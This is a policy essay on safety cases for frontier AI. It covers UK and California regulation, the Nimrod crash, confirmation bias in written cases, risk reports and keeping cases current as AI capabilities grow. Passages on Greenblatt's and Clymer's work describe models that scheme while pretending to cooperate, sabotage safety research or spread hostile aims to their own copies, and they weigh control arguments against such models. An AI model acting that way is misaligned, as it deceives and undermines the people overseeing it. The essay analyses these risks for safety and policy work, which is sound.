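### Britain's missing law

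Britain requires safety cases for reactors and oil platforms but has no legislation on the safety of frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The two that directly concern assurance cases are that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims and that developers need not provide evidence of safety before release. Other gaps include the lack of legal powers to examine models or halt their deployment, and weak controls on training and internal use.

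The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise to assess a safety case, but the committee points out that AISI isn't a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so if AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can release the model anyway, whereas an offshore operator in a similar dispute with its regulator would have to wait.

The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This matters as much as verification, because technical expertise qualifies a company to argue in an assurance case that its model meets a limit, but not to set that limit. Under SB 53 and the EU code, developers largely do both.

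The government has instead favoured regulating AI where people use it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an April answer to a parliamentary question in which the minister Kanishka Narayan says this should apply to the great majority of AI systems. The approach suits software that ranks job applicants, because the employer knows the job and the applicants. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because a hospital or bank that buys access can't inspect how the model was trained or repeat the developer's tests for weapons-related capabilities. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that no single body coordinates regulation.

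Britain's guidance for ordinary AI systems includes *Annexe 5*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. It recommends assurance cases for goals such as fairness as well as safety. One of its example claims is that the "target variables", the things a system learns to predict, do not reflect structural bias. If an employer trains software to predict who will be promoted, and managers used to promote men more readily, the claim is false even if the software predicts promotions accurately. The developer has to explain how it looked for such a problem and keep records that support the explanation.

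The guidance also suggests different versions of a case for different readers. A rejected applicant could get a plain summary, while auditors get the full argument and access to a repository of sensitive evidence. Frontier developers could protect their secrets the same way while still showing auditors the evidence. But the guidance doesn't require anyone to submit a case for the regulator's approval, and the ICO is reviewing the guidance after changes to data protection law.

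### Proposals to go further

On the day the Commons committee published its report, Newsom released recommendations to strengthen California's law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) says the recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January 2027.

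The recommendations address two weaknesses of SB 53 by adding outside verification and a power to stop a model. But to use an emergency shutdown, officials have to notice the emergency and justify intervening, whereas an offshore regulator can withhold acceptance simply because it is unconvinced. Continuous verification might remove much of this difference if a developer could not proceed without it.

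Newsroom America drew on the governor's press releases, and the people it quotes are supporters, so their praise is weak evidence of how the legislature would receive the proposals. One obvious objection is that the new recommendations include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, while the preamble to SB 53, an existing California law, says the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The standards would have to be much lighter for a small company than for a frontier laboratory, or they would impose large costs where the risk is low.

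*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The government would be able to block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A power to block training would go beyond anything in the state laws and bring AI regulation much closer to the offshore rule.

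David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company is asking for rules that suit it, according to *AI leaders beg*, which Axios published in December 2026. He has a point, since Anthropic has already invited in embedded evaluators, and a rule requiring them would burden it less than its rivals. But a company that sincerely believed in the practice would also adopt it early. The power to block training is harder to explain as self-interest, unless Anthropic expects to be on unusually good terms with whoever holds that power.

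### Should a safety case be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring assurance cases by law is that a voluntary one is easiest to abandon when it matters most. A developer that delays a launch because its case has failed loses customers to a competitor that never wrote one. A legal duty would apply to both developers and put the burden of proof on the people who know most about the model.

Requiring governments to accept a safety case could improve the models as well as the documents. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime in which companies may advance when they have a strong safety case. Companies usually choose the more efficient algorithm, but under this rule they would have a reason to choose a safer one, even if it were ten times less efficient, because it would make permission easier to get.

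AI Futures Project also sees the regime as seriously vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because assessing risk is subjective. An offshore inspector who refuses a case can cite a century of engineering. A regulator who doubts that a model's low score reflects a lack of ability has much less to cite, and a refusal on political grounds could look just like an honest one. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help, though a court would face the same unsettled science.

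Regulators would need people who can find the flaws in a case, and such people are scarce. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took two and a half people about eleven weeks. If a full case raised ten questions of that difficulty, and five developers each submitted four cases a year, answering all 200 questions would take about 120 specialists working 45 weeks a year. The industry could easily pay for them through fees, and later cases could reuse some of the work, but the regulator would be hiring from the same small group as the companies. For example, one of the Carnegie report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

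Such moves make capture easier, though they don't prove it has happened. SCL, a technology law organisation, reports that a House of Lords committee investigating large language models warned of a "real and growing" risk that the industry would capture its regulators. A safety case regime is particularly exposed to this risk because the developer writes the argument, supplies the evidence and usually understands both better than the reader. It would help to keep the AI Office or its equivalent separate from the people who promote the industry, and to let outside researchers challenge a case before officials decide.

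The offshore comparison is misleading about the effects of delay. A platform waiting for acceptance produces no oil and can't cause an oil fire, but a model waiting for release may already be in use inside the company. A rule that applied only at release would therefore miss some of the danger while still keeping a useful product from the public. But if the regulator has to accept a case before training begins, the developer must argue about abilities that nobody has yet been able to measure. The developer would probably need permission in stages, each covering a limited amount of further training.

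Law can also lock in a method before anyone knows whether it works. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold could become outdated, because the definition would not cover an equally capable model that needed fewer operations. The act does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

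Governments already have enough reason to require developers to submit a full argument, with the evidence, to a regulator before release. This duty is less likely to go out of date than a list of tests, provided that officials don't turn the first case they accept into a template. A general power to refuse release is harder to justify until regulators can explain consistently why one case passes and another fails. For the few risks that could kill thousands of people, however, waiting for that consistency may be worse than some wrong refusals, so a legislature could grant the power for those risks first.

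## Does writing the argument down make reviewers more critical or less?

Requiring a written argument helps only if somebody reads it critically. Britain began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, and by 2005 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance fleet had a signed safety case. In September 2006, a Nimrod on a routine mission over Afghanistan caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

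### A hazard already on the list

Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct low in the fuselage. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, traced the danger back almost four decades. The plane's makers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the duct system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The bay where the fire started had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

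The Nimrod safety case was the best chance to find the fault. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, and the customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

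BAE Systems listed the danger as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. The company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully either. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Clifford-Marsh reported for the trade site Army Technology that the team's leader, Baber, told the inquest they had graded an explosion in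 the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct but gave only a probable source for the fuel.

Behind all this he found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If fires of this kind struck the fleet at random once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be

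e^(−30/10) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

So 30 years without such a fire rule out only rates higher than about one a decade. The aircraft had also changed when it got permanent refuelling equipment, and 15 years without a fire after that would rule out only rates above one every five years. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

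The written case was therefore partly useful, because it listed H73 where a reader could find it. But it also did harm, because each organisation could assume that another had done the checking, and a signed document gave all of them a reason to stop looking. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

### Looking for what you have been asked to find

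Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem starts earlier, with the task of arguing for a set conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies: people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence for it.

Two honest engineers could find different evidence in the same Nimrod file if they were given different tasks. One, asked to show that the bay is safe, would find 30 years of flights, a record of inspections and a design that met the standards of its day. The other, asked how the bay could catch fire, would notice fuel couplings next to a very hot pipe. Everything the first engineer writes may be true, and more time would not help much, because the engineer would spend it collecting more of the same evidence. The finished document doesn't show where the engineer didn't look, so a reader who checks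 every statement in it will find nothing wrong.

The measure of evidence that Good and Turing used makes the consequence precise. What matters is how often an unsafe system would also get a convincing safety case. Suppose skilled authors can produce one for 95 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. A reader who starts at even odds and is then handed a convincing case should move only to

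0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

The figures are invented, but the point applies to any assurance case. The better its writers are at arguing, the less evidence a convincing case provides that the system is safe, unless an unsafe system is harder to argue for than a safe one.

According to Andrew Rae, Leveson also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary. Rae reported this in a 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Haddon-Cave similarly complains that a GSN diagram whose top goal is that the aircraft is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and found a "false comfort in complexity" in them.

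Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace, mostly without safety cases, don't "suffer from it in spades". A later message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under regimes that use safety cases and regimes that don't. Its writer saw no systematic bias in the assessors who work with safety cases.

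These are fair challenges, but they come from personal experience, and a bias that affects nearly everyone in a profession is hard to see from inside it. They also don't rule out that both regimes have the problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) dismisses some of the usual objections as resting on false premises, but counts the risk of confirmation bias among the credible ones. This concession is more convincing because all three authors work on safety cases at York, where GSN began.

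Agreement between authors and reviewers is hard to interpret. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's work, Bowman said that reviewers disagreed with the company on some details but agreed that it had shown the risk to be very low. The reviewers might have agreed because Anthropic was right, or because they had adopted its way of looking at the question. Only faults that the reviewers found for themselves could help to distinguish these explanations.

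### When a failed case stops nothing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that the most important safety cases will be made. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), he considered AI systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually every computer task. A high-assurance case for such a system would be a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster is very low, perhaps below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies would succeed in making such cases at under 20 per cent if they built these systems within four years.

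Part of his reason is security. The company would have to stop the most determined efforts of the world's most capable states to steal the model, and he thought no AI company was likely to manage that in time. The other part is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. Greenblatt's estimates show how far the available evidence falls short:

1. Suppose the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all point away from scheming. He thought this about 15 per cent likely.
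2. He would then still put the probability of scheming at around 3 per cent.
3. Getting from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent takes further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 12.
4. An argument that the company could control a scheming model might supply a factor of ten, but he saw a 40 per cent chance that this would prove infeasible at a bearable cost. Even a factor of ten would leave the risk at 0.3 per cent.

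AI systems could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt optimistically imagined one year of work at three times the normal rate and another at ten times. That adds eleven years' worth of research, or about six after he halves it for delays and other losses. But most of the gain comes from the faster systems, and the company would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

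He also expected no company to hold back merely because it could not make the case, because a pause long enough to fix these problems would take many years and end the company's chances of competing. He said a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from the others.

The four years in his forecast are not over, but the forecast is consistent so far with OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026, which treat a true safety case as an aspiration.

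His second argument, about honesty, depends on the first. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he writes that asking researchers for a safety case has bad effects on their thinking because it makes them argue that a model is safe. If the company would release the model anyway, the case can only make the company look better or worse, and the company would prefer to look better. Employees then have less reason to look for signs of danger. They may also spend months on tests whose results would go into the case if reassuring but wouldn't change anyone's plans if alarming.

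Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. Each report would set out the strongest evidence on both sides, describe incidents and broken commitments, include staff interviews, and identify where the evidence is too thin to rule a danger out. It would not have to reach a verdict. Outside reviewers without a conflict of interest would check it and say publicly whether the redactions hid anything important.

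Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, which is that the burden of proof belongs on the developer. When evidence is scarce, it matters politically whether the public hears that "the company cannot show this is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, or that "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to go on. Greenblatt accepts that developers should carry the burden, but he expects the demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doesn't believe a badly argued case would shock anyone into action. He would still have a company say when it can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and would allow a safety case inside the risk report, with criticism attached.

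One reader of the article doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report partly supports this doubt. It has the name Greenblatt wanted and a section on limitations, but all eight of its numbered claims about misalignment are reassuring. A document's title makes little difference if its authors still have to conclude that the risk is low.

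Joshua Clymer, who wrote one of the papers that brought safety cases to AI, found that trying to construct one made him notice a danger that testing would probably miss. A model might turn hostile so rarely that no test catches it, then pass the argument that persuaded it to all the other copies. This gave him the idea of using a mixture of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* reports his view that most of the value of safety cases would come from clearer thinking by researchers. However, Clymer was exploring what a good case would need and had no product to approve. Even he prefers risk reports for now, because they are less work and more politically acceptable.

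Greenblatt's argument is strongest where a failed case has no consequences, which suggests giving a reviewer a veto. A veto makes it more likely that a bad case has consequences, but it also gives the author a stronger motive to persuade, which can make the document more biased. Someone other than the author therefore has to look for the faults.

### Giving somebody the opposite job

The usual reply to Leveson is to make people search for defeaters, as Barrett and colleagues recommend and as OpenAI now does by commissioning a dissenting report. If critics often defeat the cases for unsafe systems, a case that survives them is stronger evidence that the system is safe. Suppose critics cut the share of unsafe systems that get a convincing case from 80 per cent to 20, and the share of safe ones from 95 to 90. A convincing case would then raise the same reader's confidence that the system is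 safe from 50 per cent to about 82.

Independent review can still fail, as it did with Nimrod, where QinetiQ was the independent adviser but did not do the reading the role required. Haddon-Cave's speech draws on a list of traps by Tim Kelly of York, who helped develop GSN. One trap is an imbalance of skills. A case needs someone able to build it and someone able to challenge it, and the challenger is too often missing. A critic needs time, knowledge of the system and something to lose by approving it too easily, and the Nimrod's own crews had more to lose than any consultant.

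Eliminative argument builds the search into the structure of the case. The author begins with a claim, lists every reason it might be false and gains confidence only by removing those reasons. Evidence that removes none of them adds nothing. For the claim that fire in the Nimrod's bay was a tolerable risk, the list might have begun like this:

| Reason for doubt | What would remove it |
|---|---|
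| Fuel can get into the bay | Tests of refuelling and of the couplings under pressure |
| The duct is hot enough to ignite it | Measurements of surface temperature and of gaps in the insulation |
| A fire there would spread before anyone could put it out | A suppression system, or proof that the crew could reach the bay |
| The good record is luck | A calculation of what 30 years can rule out |

Here, the record that reassured everybody is treated as one more thing to doubt. This directly addresses the part of Leveson's objection about the choice of evidence. It addresses the part about the author's judgement less well, because the same people may decide both which doubts to list and what counts as removing them. The Nimrod team, in effect, removed hazard H73 by calling it tolerable.

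A more drastic proposal is to have somebody argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer et al. suggested that reviewers of AI systems consider such a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that the idea's inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Clymer et al. described their proposal in little detail.

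The objection about the ministry is weaker than it looks. In 2009 Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases become "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. They would be short and easy to understand, the services would write them in-house, and front-line crews would have a major role. He wanted them defined simply as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry's replies appear in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of the aviation regulator that Britain set up after his review. The ministry rejected the new name, saying it would cause confusion and wasn't needed to achieve the intent. It accepted the definition for aircraft, and agreed in principle to bring the cases in-house and shorten them. Haddon-Cave noted at the time that it had accepted 80 of the 84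 recommendations.

So the ministry rejected the name "Risk Case" but kept most of what Haddon-Cave meant by it. His Risk Case was a reformed safety case, written by the people responsible for the aircraft, not an opposing argument of the kind Clymer et al. have in mind. The ministry's answer is therefore not evidence about whether such an opposing argument would work.

The people who write an opposing argument, or risk case, need the same access to the model as the developer's staff, and a company is unlikely to pay for an equally strong team to argue against its own safety case. A weak risk case could be worse than none, because it would make the safety case look stronger to the regulator. Risk cases seem most useful for the few decisions where a mistake would be irreversible and a second team's wages are a trivial cost.

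### Bad practice or a bad method?

Feakins and colleagues say "paper safety" results when people do safety cases incorrectly and produce bureaucratic documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion. In their view, a safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt says companies should do instead. They think his criticism accurately describes how AI companies might misuse the method and echoes debates that safety engineers have had for years.

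Haddon-Cave takes much the same position. He said the Nimrod's safety case created false security, but in 2017 he still told an audience of nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable tools in modern risk management". His complaints were about length, obscure language, outsourcing, and audits of process rather than substance, all of which a careful organisation could avoid.

Organisations keep making the same mistakes with safety cases. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001, heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulations. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Work on the Nimrod safety case began in the same year. Two industries, both with legal duties and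 experienced engineers, made nearly the same mistakes within a few years of each other. If a method goes wrong in the same way so often, its advocates should count those failures when judging how well it works, much as a doctor judging a drug counts the patients who forget to take it.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe, and gives Nimrod as the example. The alternatives to safety cases deserve the same scrutiny. A company can just as easily fill in a compliance checklist without thinking, and even a risk report of Greenblatt's kind could become several hundred pages of incidents that nobody reads. We need evidence to tell whether safety cases do better or worse than these alternatives.

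### How thin the evidence is

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins summarise a 2017 study for NASA in which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and extracted seven claims that people make for the method. These include claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, improve the allocation of responsibility and offer an efficient route to certification.

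Practitioners were often positive, but the study relied entirely on the literature and on what people said about their own work, and very little of the literature was systematic. Self-reports are especially weak evidence here because an engineer who has spent years on a safety case will tend to think it was worthwhile, and if Leveson is right, the work itself encourages that belief. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard accounts of big projects that used safety cases as little more than detailed anecdotes.

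They conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and add that most other safety activities are no better supported. They also worry about cost, since money spent on a safety case could have gone to finding faults. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends the method to AI companies but likewise concedes that there is little empirical evidence that it works, while noting that practitioners mostly think it does.

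Accidents are too rare to settle this question. Suppose one fleet averages one catastrophic fire every ten years, and a second fleet, with a good safety case, averages half as many. After ten years, the expected numbers of fires are 1 and 0.5, which is too small a difference to tell the fleets apart. Companies also keep their safety cases confidential, and few would pay to assure the same system twice just for a comparison.

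Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore propose studying the steps by which a safety case might help prevent accidents. In their example, engineers assure aircraft software with a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether the engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. They propose testing whether a clearer and more rigorous argument makes almost no difference to familiar software, such as a wheel-braking system on a piloted airliner, but a real difference to something new, such as software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, a written argument should help most with systems like frontier models. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also warn that too much formality could hide the doubts that are hardest to formalise.

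It is easier to test whether a written argument makes reviewers more critical than whether it prevents accidents. Researchers could plant the same faults in two versions of the evidence, one arranged as an assurance case and one without the argument, and give each version to a different group of reviewers. They would then count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. A third group could receive the assurance case with instructions to show that the system is dangerous, which would test Leveson's explanation directly.

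The obstacle to testing this experimentally is finding enough qualified reviewers. If reviewers find a planted fault 50 per cent of the time without the written argument and 40 per cent of the time with it, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 390 reviewers in each group. Planting ten faults in each file could reduce that to about 40, but only if finding one fault were unrelated to a reviewer's chance of finding the others. In practice, a careful reviewer will find more of all ten, so the number needed is somewhere between 40 and 390.

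Until someone runs such a study, Nimrod is better evidence about how readers behave than about the effect of writing an argument down. The argument was written down and the fatal hazard was numbered, but the people paid to object had not opened the reports. A written argument gives a determined critic something definite to attack, but a company still has to find that critic, and if it spends its whole safety budget on the document, it may have no money left to hire one.

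## How long does a case stay true?

Even the best critic can only judge a system as it is on the day of the review. The landlord's boiler case assumed that nobody would alter the flue before October. If a builder boxes in the flue in June, the inspection record is still accurate but no longer supports the claim. Jaradat and Graydon (2014) explain in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that changes to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate evidence in this way. Engineers have traditionally checked for this by hand, rereading the argument after each change.

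### What can change after somebody signs

The most obvious way a frontier developer changes its system is by training a new version of the model, and the old test scores then come from a different model. Even a small update is hard to assess, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in ways unrelated to the update's purpose. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore recommends releasing changes to machine-learning components in phases, starting with limited use, and updating and reapproving the case at the end.

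The people who rely on a case may not control the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital could write a careful case for its triage assistant in March and find in April that the underlying model has changed.

A model's measured ability can change even if its weights do not. Suppose a model scored 12 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, and a year later somebody finds a prompting method that raises its score to 35 per cent. If the developer had claimed that the model could not score above 30 per cent, that claim was already false when the developer signed it, and other claims that rest on the same testers' work need to be reviewed. If the developer instead connects the model to a program that finds weaknesses in software, the old claim may still be true of the model alone, but it no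 longer covers the system that people use.

The users can change too. A developer might first sell a model only to banks' security teams and later open it to the public, which brings in attackers the case didn't cover. An incident can show that a premise was wrong even if the system hasn't changed. An attack with another company's model can also show this, if it uses a method the developer hadn't listed.

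### How long a fourfold margin lasts

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study published on 20 November, report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't carry out a certain attack because the attack would take an expert 40 hours and the model's time horizon is 10. If the developer wants the same claim to cover the model's successors, the fourfold margin will last for two doublings:

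3.6 × log₂ 4 = 7.2 months

An eightfold margin would last only 3.6 months longer than a fourfold one. The doubling time matters just as much. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A developer who used that older trend would have expected the fourfold margin to last more than a year.

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is a reason to doubt this. Progress also comes in jumps. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.6 on the 3.6-month trend. A single release could therefore reduce a fourfold margin to 1.7, so developers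 should check the margin before every release instead of waiting for the seventh month.

The initial size of the margin also matters. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For an attack that takes an expert 48 hours, the central estimate gives a fourfold margin. The upper bound gives none, and a cautious developer would measure the margin from there.

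In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, so the fourfold margin would run out after 6.5 to 7.9 months. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 40-hour estimate for the attack is right, the margin could then last from 3 to 11.5 months. Timing the same people on the attack and the test tasks would narrow this range, because much of the error would cancel out.

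Doubling the time a task takes people does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A fourfold margin between 5 and 20 minutes would therefore offer almost no protection. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as the calculation assumes.

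The calculation also assumes that the dangerous ability grows as fast as performance on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks. Progress is slower where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A claim that a model can't plan original research may therefore stay true longer than a claim that it can't hack.

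Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He finds that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If a factor of 33 applied to the attack, the fourfold margin would really be 132-fold and would last about two years. But a hacker who can keep trying needs far less than 80 per cent success, so a developer relying on Naam's ratio would have to show that it holds for hacking.

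The retries also weaken the developer's original argument. A model with a horizon of 10 hours fails half of all 10-hour tasks, but it may still complete an occasional 40-hour one. The claim that it cannot carry out the attack could therefore be false well before its horizon reaches 40 hours.

The time a review takes also reduces the margin. METR's November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research came out 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered, or about one doubling time.

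Even if a model doesn't change, the developer has to forecast improvements in how people use it. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and better software around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Once these allowances are used up, the developer must write a new case. The gains could come faster than expected, and the developer will know this only if it keeps testing its old models with new methods.

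### Tying claims to indicators

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan et al. (2024) propose a system for noticing such changes and revising the case. They borrow two methods from self-driving cars. The developer stores the argument in a form that software can check against the current state of the AI system. It also ties claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits. When an indicator passes its limit, the software flags the affected claim, and people decide how to revise the argument or the system. Cârlan et al. demonstrate the method on the cyber inability template. An invented set of indicators for that case might look like this:

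| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores below 30 per cent on the exercises | Best score that anyone has obtained with it | 24 per cent | Repeat all the tests with the new method |
| The test set-ups cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Tools that users connect to it | Any type of tool that the testers did not use | Add a set-up with that tool |
| The developer has considered the right attackers | Skills of users caught attempting attacks | Several experts among them | Add risk models for skilled attackers |
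| The list of attacks is complete | Incidents at any developer | One attack of an unlisted kind | Reopen the branch on novel attacks |

The first trigger is set below the limit in the claim to leave time for the revision. If the best score rises by two points a month and a revision takes three months, a trigger at 24 per cent gives the developer just enough time. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which applies similar indicators to automated vehicles, requires the argument to remain valid while a vehicle is in service. A trigger at 30 per cent would break that rule because the developer would start work only once the claim had failed. The paper also lists new laws, standards and best practices as reasons for revision.

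Cârlan et al. stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right. If the exercises are a poor substitute for real attacks, the best score can stay at 12 per cent for years while the model becomes dangerous.

### Cases that update themselves

Software can do some of the maintenance. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool for automated driving systems that works out which goals a change affects, directly or indirectly, and redoes only the work those goals need. Zhao uses the same idea in a "living" safety case for a chatbot that answers questions from a store of documents. When someone updates the documents, the software rechecks whatever depends on them and reuses the other results.

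Rechecking only the claims that a change affects saves less work for a frontier model than for a car. Replacing a car's camera may leave the evidence about its brakes untouched, but nearly every claim in an inability case depends on the same network, so a new version affects all of those claims. The developer can rerun the tests automatically but can't safely skip many of them.

Zhao's system can also calculate new evidence without running a test. In the case study, the chatbot starts with 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate and gains 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate. The software takes the weighted average and records 92 per cent. That is the accuracy of the whole collection, but if half the users' questions are about the new documents, the accuracy for users is 87.5 per cent.

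After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. The policy requires an error rate below 3 per cent, and the software automatically restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4 per cent. In Zhao's example, the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, which triggers both an alert and the return to the previous version. This works well for common errors. If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, a sample of 1,000 will trigger a false alert about one time in 50, or roughly seven times a year with daily checks, which engineers could tolerate. But a sample of that size would almost always miss dangerous help that a model gives in one conversation in 100,000.

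Restoring the old version of the model helps only if the update caused the problem. If users have found a better way to prompt the model, the same method may well work on the old version.

Zhao tested the approach on just one chatbot and acknowledges that it works best with numerical evidence. Where judgement is needed, Zhao proposes that the software wait for a review signed by an expert. Lee and colleagues give outsiders a larger role. Developers would update the case with one tool, and government bodies or accredited third parties would check it with another. A registry would keep every approved version so that auditors can trace the changes. This process is slower but safer, because a case that changes every week can become very different from the one its reviewers approved. The software could add new numbers within agreed limits automatically, but any change to a claim or an argument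 step should need a new signature.

### From design to retirement

Revising a case after release does not make up for decisions it left out from the start. Feakins and colleagues want a single case to run from design to retirement. They object that Clymer et al. concentrate on a "deployment window" and that Hilton and colleagues propose separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case". In their view, splitting the work this way obscures how a decision at one stage affects another.

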